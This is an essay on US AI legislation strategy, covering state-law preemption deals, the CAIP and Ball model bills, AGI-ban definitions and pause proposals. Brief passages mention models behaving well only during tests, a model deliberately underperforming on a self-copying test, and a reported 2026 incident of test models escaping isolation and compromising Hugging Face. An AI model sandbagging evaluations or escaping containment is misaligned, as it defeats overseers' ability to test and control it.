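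The Senate vote did make it harder to preempt state AI laws without replacing them. Bullock saw a growing number of politicians rejecting that approach. He also noted that outside the reconciliation procedure, Republicans would need seven Democratic senators to overcome a filibuster. Any later moratorium would therefore probably have to come with federal AI rules.

This was real progress for safety groups, but they now had to decide which federal rules would be worth giving up state laws for, and they could not settle that by opposition alone. Their allies in the child safety groups and the unions had no particular reason to reach the same answer.

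### Leicht's case for a deal

In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, published before the 2026 midterm elections, AI politics writer Anton Leicht says he thinks safety groups drew the wrong lesson from the moratorium fight. Child safety groups and unions readily agreed that the moratorium was a bad idea, he argues, because it would have overridden all of their preferred laws at once. Getting them to support a particular proposal is much harder. A union worried about jobs has no good reason to back a law on frontier AI safety when it could back one about jobs.

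After Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt the construction of data centres, Leicht argued in *Press Play To Continue* that the coalition against preemption worked "because stopping legislation is easy to rally around". He says a coalition for a pause would have to settle details, and the other groups in it have bigger lobbies than the safety groups. He expects safety groups to lose those arguments. They might get a pause without the export controls needed to stop development from moving abroad, or limits on releasing models but none on what companies do with them internally.

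Leicht concludes from this that safety groups should trade. The public increasingly cares about AI, but mostly about its effects on jobs and children, and he sees no reason to expect that concern to produce good law on catastrophic risk. Some safety advocates hope to add their own provisions to other people's bills. Leicht replies that when a bill is close to passing and industry wants something removed, the provisions with the weakest backing are dropped first, and other groups won't risk their own law to save them.

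Leicht thinks money makes this worse. Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by the venture capital firm a16z and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, started with $100 million. Leicht expects congressional offices to avoid safety groups if talking to them might provoke attack ads. Voters care enough about child safety to protect its advocates from such pressure, but few base their votes on frontier AI safety.

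Leicht's deal would give industry fairly broad preemption, covering frontier safety and some other subjects where state laws might become a burdensome patchwork. In return, Congress would pass narrow but strong safety rules. Turning California's SB 53 into federal law would not be enough, because safety groups already have SB 53 and saw little danger of losing it. Leicht thinks they would need at least light-touch testing before deployment, or some minimal regulation of frontier companies as entities.

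He wanted the negotiations to begin in private, because allies would remember if safety groups publicly showed interest in a deal that then fell through. Groups that couldn't be seen supporting the deal could express mild reservations in public and let congressional offices know that they would not fight it. He accepts that this would lose them some goodwill among their allies, and that Congress might pass nothing anyway. He thinks even a failed attempt could persuade the super PAC's backers that safety groups were not their worst enemies.

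### The risk of trading from weakness

Opponents of such a deal can reply that state laws exist now, while much of what safety groups would get is a promise. Preemption can take effect the day the president signs the bill, but testing before deployment needs standards, staff, money and an administration willing to enforce it. Suppose, for illustration, that the state laws are worth 2 to an advocate, and that the federal rules are worth 4 if the government enforces them and nothing if it doesn't. The deal is worth taking only if the chance of enforcement is above one half. If the deal also blocks future state laws worth 1, the chance has to be above three quarters.

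Blackburn raised the same problem in her answer to Cruz. She wanted the federal protections passed before states lost the power to act. A bill could partly address this by delaying preemption until the federal duties are in force, but it couldn't guarantee that a later administration would enforce them.

Bullock and Leicht also disagree about how broad the preemption should be. Bullock argues that it should cover roughly what the federal rules cover. A federal law on transparency and whistleblowers could displace the matching parts of SB 53, for instance, but it should leave state laws on self-driving cars alone. He cites the deregulation of the airlines in 1978. Congress, which by then had decades of experience with aviation, barred states from regulating fares, routes and services but let them keep their rules on such matters as airport zoning and airlines' liability for damaged luggage.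 Leicht wants the preemption to be broader than the safety rules, because otherwise industry has little reason to agree. Safety groups would then be giving up some laws that matter to other groups, which is why he expects their allies to be angry.

A weak bargaining position also makes a deal harder to enforce. If Leicht is right that safety groups are about to lose influence, they will have less power later to stop Congress from cutting the testing budget or softening the rules. And a statute can't require a super PAC to leave them alone. Leicht acknowledges part of this difficulty when he warns that a public offer from the safety side could look desperate.

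Leicht's argument depends heavily on timing. He expected the midterms to make AI politics more partisan and to shrink the opening for frontier safety rules. Congress passed no deal before the elections, and Democrats then won both chambers. Rep. Lori Trahan is now rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that more protective state laws would survive, which is better for safety groups than the trade Leicht described. So far, waiting seems to have improved the terms. But Leicht also warned that a sympathetic Democratic Congress might produce bills that never become law, and Trump can still veto Trahan's bill if Congress passes it.

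### When "no" stops working

One warning sign is that a defeated proposal keeps coming back in new forms. Preemption has done so repeatedly.

| Date | Form of the proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, with no federal rules | The House passed it |
| June 2025 | Ten years, then five with exceptions, tied to broadband money | The Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
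| November 2025 | Provision for the defence bill | No preemption statute followed |
| December 2025 | Executive order setting up a task force to challenge state laws | Trump signed it without needing Congress |
| June 2026 | Three-year bar on state regulation of AI development, with federal audits and incident reports | The sponsors reworked the draft |

A proposal sometimes comes back in a form its critics find less objectionable. Between May 2025 and June 2026, the proposal before Congress changed from a ten-year ban with nothing in return to a three-year ban with federal duties on developers. Opposition probably contributed a lot to that change, since the sponsors kept having to look for votes.

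But each concession also gives some coalition members a reason to leave. A child safety group whose laws are exempt has less reason to oppose the bill. A group that complained in 2025 that Congress offered nothing in return now has to say whether audits and incident reports are enough. If it repeats the old objection, sponsors can fairly answer that they have already addressed it.

Sponsors may also stop consulting their critics. Outsiders can rarely see this happen, but possible signs include keeping the text private until late in the process or moving to a venue where the critics have no votes to offer. The defence bill attempt and the executive order had these features, but neither proves that anyone had given up on the critics. Leaders often keep additions to the defence bill quiet, and presidents often act alone when Congress won't.

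Still, consulting a group takes time and is only worth doing if some change to the text could win the group over or at least soften its opposition. If a group has rejected every version without naming such a change, the sponsor has no reason to show it the next draft.

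## Writing down the rules advocates would accept

An advocate who sends a congressional office usable bill text saves it work. Staff who handle AI usually handle several other subjects too, and before their boss can introduce a bill, somebody has to decide which companies it covers, which department oversees them and what the penalties are.

Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff built a theory of lobbying on this kind of help in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006). In their theory, a legislator cares about several issues and has to divide limited time, staff and information among them. A lobbyist who supplies research or draft text reduces the work she needs to do to make progress on one issue, so she gets more done on it without changing her opinions. This would explain why lobbyists spend so much of their time with legislators who already agree with them. Older theories, in which lobbyists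 buy votes or change minds, don't explain this well.

Suppose an office can spare 60 hours for AI and would need 100 to write a bill from scratch. An advocate's draft that cuts the work to 40 hours lets the office introduce a bill it already wanted, but doesn't help an office that would rather spend the 60 hours on farm policy. If Hall and Deardorff are right, model bills mostly help allies act, and an advocate with no allies in the legislature has to find some first.

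John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why advocates should write the rules before anyone asks for them. Kingdon interviewed people who worked on federal health and transport policy in the late 1970s. He concluded that problems, proposals and political conditions develop largely separately, and that major change becomes likely when all three come together, for instance after a crisis or an election. These openings tend to be short, and specialists may need years to work out a proposal and get others used to it, so advocates who start drafting when an opening appears are probably too late.

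AI safety advocates had an opening after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Helen Toner and Zach Arnold on a Common Agenda for AI Doomers* (Frazier, Toner and colleagues, 2024) discusses why so little came of it in Congress. Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that people in AI policy were not necessarily ready for the attention they received. Policymakers who called five experts might get five different answers, and once a proposal had a real chance of passing, the large technology companies mobilised against it.

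By 2026 the AI companies had published their own proposals. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that OpenAI released a full federal framework on 2 June, alongside the Great American AI Act draft and in the same week that OpenAI's chief executive met congressional leaders. The framework would write the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then preempt the states. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) released a framework in August and noted that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each already published one. Whoever writes a proposal has an advantage when legislators can't easily rewrite it, so safety groups that publish late may end up reacting to a company's text.

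### The Center for AI Policy's model bill

Two years earlier, on 9 April 2024, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small advocacy organisation in Washington, published the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, the most ambitious attempt by a safety group to write a complete statute. CAIP's *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a new federal agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, whose head the president would appoint and the Senate would confirm.

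The bill sorted AI systems into four tiers.

| Tier | Systems covered | What developers would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern | Less than 10^24 operations in the final training run | Nothing |
| Medium concern | At least 10^24 operations, but not in a higher tier | Register the training plan, test monthly, and stop training and report if the system scored 80% on any listed benchmark |
| High concern | At least one capability that could pose a major security risk, or capabilities at or near the frontier | Obtain permits |
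| Extremely high concern | The agency would write the definition within 12 months | The agency would write the deployment rules within 30 months |

The threshold for medium concern was 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the 10^26 in the June 2026 federal draft, so it would have covered many more developers.

A high-concern system needed separate permits for the hardware, the training run, possession of the model weights (the numbers that training produces and the model runs on) and deployment. Each permit covered one system, and applicants had to reapply after a substantial change. For some specialised tools, such as weather forecasting and fraud detection, they could use a form of less than two pages.

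Panels of three randomly chosen human officials, whom the bill called "AI Judges", would decide applications within 60 days. They would score each applicant on factors such as its plan for reporting incidents, its ability to predict what a model could do, and its reputation. An applicant for a deployment permit would also have to offer evidence that the system was "robustly aligned", meaning it would reliably behave as intended. The agency could demand outside audits, insurance or limits on computing power. A rejected company could go to an appeal board and then to court.

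Developers would be strictly liable for harm, so an injured person wouldn't have to prove negligence. Anyone who trained a model after the agency had refused a permit could face 10 to 25 years in prison. The president could declare an emergency for up to a year, during which the government could suspend permits, seize model weights or halt frontier development. A longer emergency would need Congress's approval.

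### What readers found in it

In *RTFB*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), a writer who takes catastrophic risk seriously, went through the bill almost section by section. He agreed with most of its core, including government monitoring of large training runs and precautions that increase with a system's capabilities. He thought the 10^24 threshold was too low and the civil liability probably too broad. He also disliked the scoring, because a company could spend heavily on a model, collect as many points as it could, and still not know in advance whether it would get a permit. He wanted more fixed requirements and fewer judgments about an applicant's reputation.

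He also asked someone who worked on unrelated political causes to read the text cold. This reader called it "a very good v1" and said its biggest mistake was creating a new agency when an existing one could do the work.

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute and an opponent of the bill, picked out a clause about rules that Congress had struck down. An agency normally can't reissue a rule that is substantially the same as one Congress has rejected. Under the bill, changing a single threshold by at least 20% would have been enough to make the rule count as different. Mowshowitz, a sympathiser, agreed that this clause should be removed. Agreeing on a specific defect would have been much harder if CAIP had published only a list of principles.

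But the text also gave opponents plenty to quote. In *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, Chilson wrote that extremists rarely propose legislation that exposes how far they will go. He said CAIP's bill would govern everything from weather forecasting to weapons, make open-source projects track their users, and let the administrator shut down the frontier industry for six months without anyone's approval. He also used the bill to attack California's SB 1047, a much milder bill sponsored by a different group.

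Jason Green-Lowe, who directed CAIP, replied on its behalf in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that the bill explicitly exempted weather models and that an emergency shutdown would lapse after two months unless the president approved it. The bill's treatment of weather models seems to fall between the two accounts, since Mowshowitz found them on the list for the short form.

Green-Lowe's answer on open source was weaker. He said that open-source projects would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to treat them fairly, but neither point settles whether the projects would have to track users. Mowshowitz, who wanted strict rules here, thought that a developer who released the weights of a high-concern model could not meet most of the deployment criteria. Anyone can copy and alter published weights, so the developer can't trace users or shut the model down. He thought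 no compromise on this would both satisfy open-source advocates and work.

### Outdated safety methods

A more general objection was that nobody yet knew which safety methods would work, and that rules adopted too early would be hard to change. CAIP addressed this by letting the agency write and revise the requirements. Mowshowitz saw the appeal of this approach, since Congress was unlikely to keep up with the technology, but he worried that the agency might keep adding requirements or come under the influence of the companies it oversaw.

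The bill also made rules easier to tighten than to loosen. The agency had to check every year whether its thresholds for high concern were adequate, but not whether they were still necessary. Chilson pointed to a provision that made it difficult to "weaken or loosen" rules. A court could set aside a rule that tightened a definition or scoring criterion only if the agency had exceeded its authority or clear and convincing evidence showed that setting the rule aside would pose no major security risk.

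Suppose the agency had awarded points in 2024 for one way of training models to refuse dangerous requests. If researchers later found that the method mostly taught models to behave well during tests, an official who wanted to drop the requirement would have had to argue for loosening a safety rule. Meanwhile, developers would have kept spending money on the method to earn the points. Requiring the agency to justify keeping each rule, as well as removing it, would have reduced this danger, but it might also have given companies a regular chance to attack rules that worked.

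Leaving the criteria out of a statute doesn't necessarily protect companies from official discretion. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Trump administration was by August 2026 regularly blocking the release of frontier models based on criteria it hadn't specified. CAIP's process at least had deadlines, written scoring rules and appeals.

### What became of the bill

Mowshowitz thought the bill had made a framework of this kind much more likely. No member of Congress had sponsored the bill when Chilson wrote in mid-2024, and Congress never enacted it. By that July the Center for AI Policy was promoting a smaller proposal. Its *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024) cited a short legislative calendar and the coming election, and asked for cybersecurity standards, emergency preparedness and protection for whistleblowers.

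The Center for AI Policy's revised *Model Legislation*, released in April 2025, now exempted developers that spent less than $1 billion on training. Independent auditors would certify a system's safeguards before the new federal office decided on a deployment permit, and innocent parties could be compensated for losses from emergency measures. These changes answered some of the complaints about breadth and unchecked power. In the same document, the center invited congressional offices to use "part or all" of the text and offered to adapt it for them, which is close to the subsidy that Hall and Deardorff describe. The organisation ran short of money and closed later that year.

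It's hard to say how much of this failure to blame on the decision to write a bill. CAIP was small, Congress passed very little AI legislation in those years, and the 2024 text went far beyond what most legislators were considering. A short list of conditions might have failed too. Still, the episode counts against the idea that good text is enough to attract a sponsor.

### "Orphaned" policies

Green-Lowe drew nearly the opposite lesson. In 2025 he argued that AI governance had at least three researchers for every advocate, and that this left many good policies "orphaned", with nobody taking them to the people who could adopt them. He would have preferred to move money and jobs from research into advocacy, but he didn't expect that to happen, so he asked researchers to write things advocates could use.

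By this he meant documents with numbers, named offices and procedures. A researcher might write that the government could require owners of advanced AI chips to register their location. Green-Lowe preferred a proposal that the Department of Energy hire three full-time staff to collect and analyse annual reports on every chip of two named models. The second version is easier to cost and to criticise. It also takes more work, because the researcher has to find out whether three people are enough.

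He listed eleven orphaned policies. One was a windfall clause, under which AI companies would promise in advance to share most of any enormous profits with the rest of humanity. Researchers had published possible profit brackets in 2020, but nobody had written the paragraph a company would put in its charter. Another was a waiver to let AI companies agree on minimum safety standards without risking an antitrust case. Researchers had proposed it in 2021, but nobody had drafted the letter for the Justice Department to sign.

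Drafting can also expose problems that are easy to miss in a general proposal. People kept asking CAIP which department would run its new office. When its staff approached the National Institute of Standards and Technology, they learned that the institute wasn't a regulator and didn't want to enforce AI safety rules. They settled on a new office in the Commerce Department. Sen. Mitt Romney proposed the same arrangement in December 2024, though Green-Lowe didn't claim that he got it from CAIP. A full draft can still leave important questions open. CAIP wanted developers to carry insurance, but Green-Lowe admitted that CAIP never satisfactorily worked out how much they should carry.

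Several readers disagreed. One thought there should be far more proposals than drafts, because a few policies probably account for most of the benefit and some attractive ones turn out to be useless or harmful. He judged only four of the eleven to be reliably good, and one of those to be peripheral. Green-Lowe replied that he accepted having five or ten ideas for every draft, but objected to spending five or ten times as many hours on ideas as on drafting when nobody had a process for choosing the best ideas and developing them further.

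That seems a fair answer, but it makes the choice of policy more important than his advice to individual researchers suggests. If eleven researchers each pick a favourite orphaned policy, congressional offices will get eleven separate drafts. The problem Toner describes would remain, and the documents would be longer.

Another reader, from a French AI safety centre, wrote that many more people agree about the risks than about the remedies, and that everyone in the movement was pushing their own idea. He thought that warning people about the risks might be more productive than promoting a particular policy, and his centre was trying to define unacceptable risks precisely enough for governments to use the definitions. Green-Lowe had tried to coordinate American groups and found that it helped somewhat. But the groups had different funders, principles and interests, and telling each other about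 their work didn't unite them behind one proposal.

CAIP's bill is an awkward case for the orphan argument. It had full text, explanatory papers and an organisation whose staff visited congressional offices, but it didn't become law. Green-Lowe could reply that one small group was never going to be enough and that the bill might have done better in a friendlier Congress. Kingdon's account gives this reply some support, because it implies that it often takes years before conditions favour a proposal. If so, advocates need organisations that can last that long.

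### A statute from a critic of state regulation

Opponents of state laws like SB 1047 also have a shortage of drafts. When Dean Ball and two co-authors published a bill in 2024 to preempt such laws, From the New World's *Making SB 1047 Illegal* conceded that their side produced "a lot more evidence than policy".

Ball then worked on AI policy in the Trump administration and left in 2025. Later that year, he published another federal proposal in *Be It Enacted*. He had long warned that states would overregulate AI, and he now wrote down what he would give in exchange for stopping them, rather than only repeating the warning.

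The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) runs to about eleven pages. It would require any developer that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous 36 months to publish a safety framework. The framework would set out which capabilities the developer considered dangerous, how it tested for them, and what would make it stop training or deploying a model. It would also have to cover risks from models the developer used only internally.

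If minors might foreseeably use its models, a developer with at least 25 million monthly US users would have to publish a separate document describing how those models are meant to behave. So would the developer of any language model designed mainly for children.

Ball explained the two thresholds with examples. A company that makes popular companion chatbots may have millions of young users and a small research budget. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory that plans to release nothing until it has built superintelligence, has a large research budget and no users. A test based on only users or only research spending would miss one of them.

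In return, for three years states could not impose new obligations on AI developers in pricing, discrimination, disclosure or mental health. They could still regulate how people and businesses used AI, and general laws on consumer protection, civil rights and privacy would continue to apply. After three years the restriction would expire, but the federal disclosure duties would remain. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce those duties.

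Ball admitted that the scope of his preemption was imperfect. Because he published the bill's text, critics could also check it against his summary. The summary says states may not enact certain laws, while the draft says they may not "adopt or enforce" laws that impose new obligations. California had recently enacted SB 53, which requires disclosure from frontier developers, and it isn't clear whether its duties would count as new. A safety group could have offered to accept the bill if Ball added a sentence protecting SB 53, and his reply would have shown how much he wanted the deal.

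A safety advocate might well have thought the deal required too little of developers, because they would choose their own danger thresholds and nobody would have the power to reject a poor framework. Ball thought this arrangement was right, because he expected prescriptive safety rules to cause more problems than they solved. But he had stated his terms, and the other side could propose different ones.

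His draft also looks more like the federal texts of 2026 than CAIP's first bill does. The June draft drew a similar line between developing AI and using it, also for three years. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) identifies the largest developers by their AI spending over the preceding 36 months, including spending by affiliates, as Ball did. CAIP could point to the outside auditors and the emergency power as resemblances to its own bill. These resemblances don't prove that the sponsors borrowed from Ball or CAIP, since companies and state laws were supplying similar ideas.

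### Why agreeing on text is harder

Ball could publish his draft without a coalition's approval. Safety groups usually need allies, who have to agree on the wording of a bill to support it together, even though they can oppose one for different reasons.

Suppose a bill has five disputed clauses, and each of two groups has an 80% chance of finding any given clause acceptable. If these chances are independent, there is a 45% chance that both groups find something to oppose, and only an 11% chance that both can accept all five clauses. In practice, the odds of agreement are better than that because groups trade, each tolerating a clause it dislikes in return for one it wants. But trading takes time and trust, while objecting jointly takes little of either.

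Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, looked for measures that would need little bargaining between two camps that had spent years attacking each other. One camp, which they called the ethicists for short, worries about harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions and surveillance. The other, the "doomers", worries about catastrophe. Many ethicists thought talk of extinction distracted people from existing abuses, and many doomers thought those abuses were trivial by comparison.

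Arnold and Toner proposed six things that each camp could want for its own reasons.

- More AI expertise in government, with better pay and faster hiring.
- Research into how to measure what AI systems can do and what harm they may cause.
- Independent audits. The government could start by requiring certification for some of the systems it buys, and could set up a body to oversee the auditors, as it does for financial audits.
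- A public system for tracking AI incidents, with powers to investigate.
- Disclosure of such things as training data, internal test results and risk management.
- Clear rules on who is liable when AI causes harm.

Measurement is one example. A test for racial bias and a test for help with biological weapons measure different things, but both need methods that other people can reproduce. Some opponents of SB 1047 said that developers didn't yet know how to judge a model's safety in advance. Zachary Arnold said that opponents who meant this should support paying for research on measurement.

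In the Frazier and colleagues discussion, Toner warned against rejecting a bill because it deals with one problem and leaves out four others, since Congress was very unlikely to agree on everything at once. This is sound advice when a bill leaves out a group's problem, but it doesn't help a group whose problem the bill makes worse.

The agenda also leaves open many decisions that drafting a statute would require. Both camps favour disclosure, but a law that covers only developers with enormous training budgets will miss a small firm whose hiring software discriminates. A law that covers every consequential use of AI will reach thousands of businesses and create opponents that a frontier safety bill wouldn't have. Both camps also favour audits, but there may not be enough competent auditors to check for both bias and dangerous capabilities. Arnold and Toner acknowledged that their list was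 not a comprehensive programme and that turning it into policy would take careful joint work.

Ball's draft would have strained such an alliance. It would have given people worried about catastrophe permanent federal disclosure duties for the largest developers, while people worried about discrimination would have got a three-year freeze on new state duties for developers to address it. The two camps could fight a ten-year moratorium together, but only those worried about catastrophe had much reason to negotiate over Ball's text.

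## How precise a specification has to be

A slogan lets a coalition avoid most of the arguments that Ball's draft would have started. In a September 2026 poll that AP reported, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. People who worry about jobs, children or extinction can all support "no superintelligence until it is safe", and it has no clauses for a company's lawyers to attack.

Congress couldn't enact the slogan because it leaves out who has to obey, what triggers the rule, which act is forbidden, what evidence would lift the rule, who would judge that evidence and what happens to violators. With only two options for each of these six parts, drafters could write 64 different rules that fit the slogan, and some of its supporters would oppose the version others had in mind.

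Precision might also win supporters. *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* (tsvibt, 2024) offered three plausible guesses about how. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work humans do.) A clearer proposal could give people something concrete to rally around, researchers who feel trapped in a race could agree on it as a way out, and people working on other kinds of AI might oppose it less if they could see that it didn't restrict their work.

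A long statute can also have a short slogan. A reader quoted in *Most “AGI ban” proposals define AGI by outcome* gave the example of the US assault weapons ban. Its name was simple, but its text defined a large-capacity magazine as one holding more than 10 rounds and let people keep and sell magazines made before the ban took effect.

### Defining AI by its outcome

Some proposals would ban any AI that could lead to human extinction. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025) argues that a government couldn't enforce such a rule in time, because only the extinction itself would conclusively prove that a system belonged in the banned category. Until then, the company could say that its model was harmless, and a prosecutor would have to prove a prediction about what the model could lead to.

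Other laws avoid this by punishing an earlier step. European regulators can fine a company for poor data security even if nobody has broken in. US export controls make it an offence to supply restricted software without a licence, whatever the supplier intended. The lawyer wants an AGI ban to work the same way, with strict liability for building systems that have listed dangerous capabilities. The essay's examples, which are not formal proposals, are replicating autonomously, acquiring resources at scale and systematically deceiving people.

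tsvibt had asked whether fuzzy definitions are really a problem, given that the law uses them all the time. The lawyer replied that society survives when a court confuses murder with manslaughter. Companies also have less to fear from a fine than a person has from prison. Multinationals legally avoid perhaps 80% of what tax law was meant to make them pay, on the lawyer's rough guess, and an AGI ban that companies avoided to that extent would be useless.

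The essay recommends the kind of thresholds used in nuclear arms control, such as 8 kg of plutonium or a missile that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. Some of these figures come from inspection standards and export guidelines rather than treaty bans. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the computation needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, while the amount of plutonium in a bomb changes slowly.

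The essay also warns that companies will exploit fuzzy definitions and design around limits on computing power. Both warnings seem right, but companies can design around capability tests too. A drafter can't prevent evasion altogether and has to choose the rule whose evasion officials are most likely to notice.

### From slogan to rule

The Sanders–Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act shows how one pair of sponsors filled in the missing parts. Other proposals filled them in differently.

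A revenue threshold, like the one in the June federal draft, limits the regulator's work but misses a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing. Sanders and Casar's 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applies the ban to every "person or entity". That wording covers such a laboratory, but officials might then have to monitor universities and hobbyists too.

A trigger can depend on computation or on capability. The temporary pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. Officials can apply that limit before a training run starts. But suppose the computation needed for a given capability falls each year to a third of what it was. After two years, a developer could use roughly 10^24 operations to build a system that used to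 take 10^25, and the limit would not cover that system unless someone had lowered it.

The bill defines the AI it would permanently ban by capability. The 3 September summary covered AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, which arguably described chatbots already on sale. The version introduced on 23 September narrowed this to AI that exceeds human performance across "most domains", according to the press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. This still leaves unclear which domains count and whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert. The ban also covers any system able to destroy or disempower humanity. That comes close to defining AI by its outcome, since it's hard to prove that a system could do this without letting it try.

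The rule could forbid either releasing a dangerous system or building one. A release is easy to see. The EU's AI Act forbids the release of systems for prohibited practices such as social scoring, but according to the lawyer's essay, a company can still build those systems internally. This is a serious gap for superintelligence, because a company could use an unreleased model to design its successor. Sanders and Casar would forbid both development and deployment. To enforce the ban on development, officials would need to know what companies were doing inside their data centres.

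The condition for ending the prohibition is harder to settle. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others have called for a ban that lasts until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in". This is close to the slogan's meaning, but nobody has said how to measure a consensus, and a government could claim one whenever it liked. The Sanders–Casar pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Anyone could check whether that had happened, but it wouldn't show that the technology is safe. President Trump's appointees could also end the pause by setting weak rules. He told the United Nations that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The bill's ban on superintelligence has no end, so it goes further than "until it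 is safe".

Someone also has to judge the evidence. A new department could hire people to do this, but it would take time to set up, and the Sanders–Casar bill would keep the pause in place until then. An existing department could start sooner. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Sens. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would put a testing programme in the Department of Energy. CongressDocket's summary describes classified tests, attempts to break the models' safeguards and, where feasible, assessments by third parties. But the department already has other jobs, and the bill leaves permanent oversight to a plan due within 360 days.

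Finally, harsher penalties require more exact definitions. The June draft's maximum fine of $1 million a day comes to $365 million a year, less than 1% of revenue for a company that takes in $40 billion. Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains as forcing a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. No company could treat that as a business expense, as it might a fine. But American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids, and they might find "most domains" too vague.

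A hypothetical finished specification could require any company that trains a model with more than 10^25 operations to test whether the model can copy itself onto outside computers. If the model completes 80% of the listed steps, the company would have to stop training and using it until the Department of Energy confirms, from its own tests, that the model can no longer do so. Executives who knowingly continue could go to prison.

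A government could enforce that rule, but critics now have plenty to attack. They can ask why the limit is 80% and not 90%. A company could train its model to stop at 79%, or the model might recognise the test and deliberately underperform. A test for self-copying doesn't address fears about engineered viruses. People who wanted superintelligence banned for good will notice that the rule sets conditions for resuming work on it.

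### Pausing on a condition or at once

In March 2023, more than 1,000 technology leaders and researchers asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause would apply whether or not any model had failed a test.

Later that year, safety researchers argued about whether to seek a conditional pause instead. Supporters said that stopping later would let them study more powerful models, which should teach them more about making such models safe. They also expected the will to pause to grow as evidence of danger accumulated. They thought more people would agree that nobody should build a very dangerous system than would support stopping work on models that seemed harmless. They also worried that an early pause would end in a sudden jump, because chips and methods would have kept improving during the pause.

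People who wanted to stop sooner replied that laws and treaties take years. If governments waited for a model to fail a test before they began to negotiate, they would probably be too late. An unconditional pause is also harder to game and much easier to explain, since a campaigner may have the public's attention for about five words, which is too few to describe a testing procedure.

Events in 2026 have given each side some evidence. In July OpenAI disclosed that models under testing had broken out of an isolated environment and compromised the AI company Hugging Face. That counts against the idea that developers can safely build a dangerous model and then test it. But supporters of a conditional pause had predicted that such incidents would create political will, and the sponsors of the superintelligence ban did cite them as their reason for acting. So far legislators have introduced bills,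 but none has become law.

The Irreplaceable campaign's plan to halt first and legislate afterwards is attractive because Congress could pass a short halt without settling most of the questions above. Congress would still have to define "frontier", and somebody would still have to write the law that ends the halt.

The agenda-setter model suggests why that second step is risky. Suppose again that the pivotal legislator prefers rules at 4 on a scale from 0 to 10. After a frightening incident she temporarily prefers 8, and Congress enacts a halt at 10. When her alarm fades, she prefers 4 again. The halt is now 6 steps from what she wants, so she would accept any replacement down to 0. A safety group that had its replacement ready might keep strict rules in place. If a company drafted the replacement, it could get rid of the rules, provided the president signed the bill. So although a halt lets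 Congress act before the details exist, it makes having a detailed bill ready more important.

### The data centre moratorium

Sanders and Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had already introduced a bill in March 2026 to pause construction of new datacenters. Noor, in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, reported that they wanted the moratorium to allow time for federal guardrails. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) sets out what the halt would cover and what would end it.

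The bill mixes exact and vague definitions. One test covers sites that can draw more than 20 megawatts and have either very power-hungry server racks or liquid cooling. If that were the only test, companies could evade it by building many 19-megawatt sites on separate plots of land. So the bill also covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase it doesn't define. A company could not be sure that its 19-megawatt site was legal, which discourages evasion but also gives its lawyers something to challenge.

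The bill would stop companies from building or upgrading data centres, but they could keep training models in existing ones. A safety group that wanted to halt frontier training would therefore get a limit on future growth, which might take a year or more to affect the largest training runs.

The moratorium would end only after Congress had passed laws on a long list of subjects. These laws would have to require government approval of AI products before release, prevent job losses, and share the industry's wealth with the public. New data centres could not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and they would need local consent and union jobs. Catastrophic risk appears only under product approval, in a clause that also covers privacy and the well-being of working families.

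These conditions also have less legal force than they seem to. One Congress can't bind the next, so a later majority could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of them.

### When Congress enacts only part of it

That list fits Leicht's prediction that safety groups would have to share a pause with stronger allies. His main objection is that a pause works only with an enforceable international treaty, which is the hardest part politically. If the United States stopped alone, chips, money and researchers would eventually regroup in a country that hadn't stopped, even if there were only one. Congress could pass a domestic halt long before diplomats finished a treaty, and politicians looking towards the next presidential primaries would take the early win and promise to deal with the treaty later. Leicht thinks such a partial pause would be worse than none, although partial success is still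 worth having with most policies.

The bills partly support him. In place of a treaty, the data centre bill would ban exports of chips for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. Leicht objects that the ban does nothing about chips already abroad or supply chains that move over time. It would also affect allies, since few countries are likely to adopt every American requirement, including those on union labour and local consent. The superintelligence bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements, but its pause would start at once, whether or not any other country agreed to stop. Neither bill has passed, so they don't show what Congress would remove from a better draft, but the sponsors of both left out a requirement that other countries stop too.

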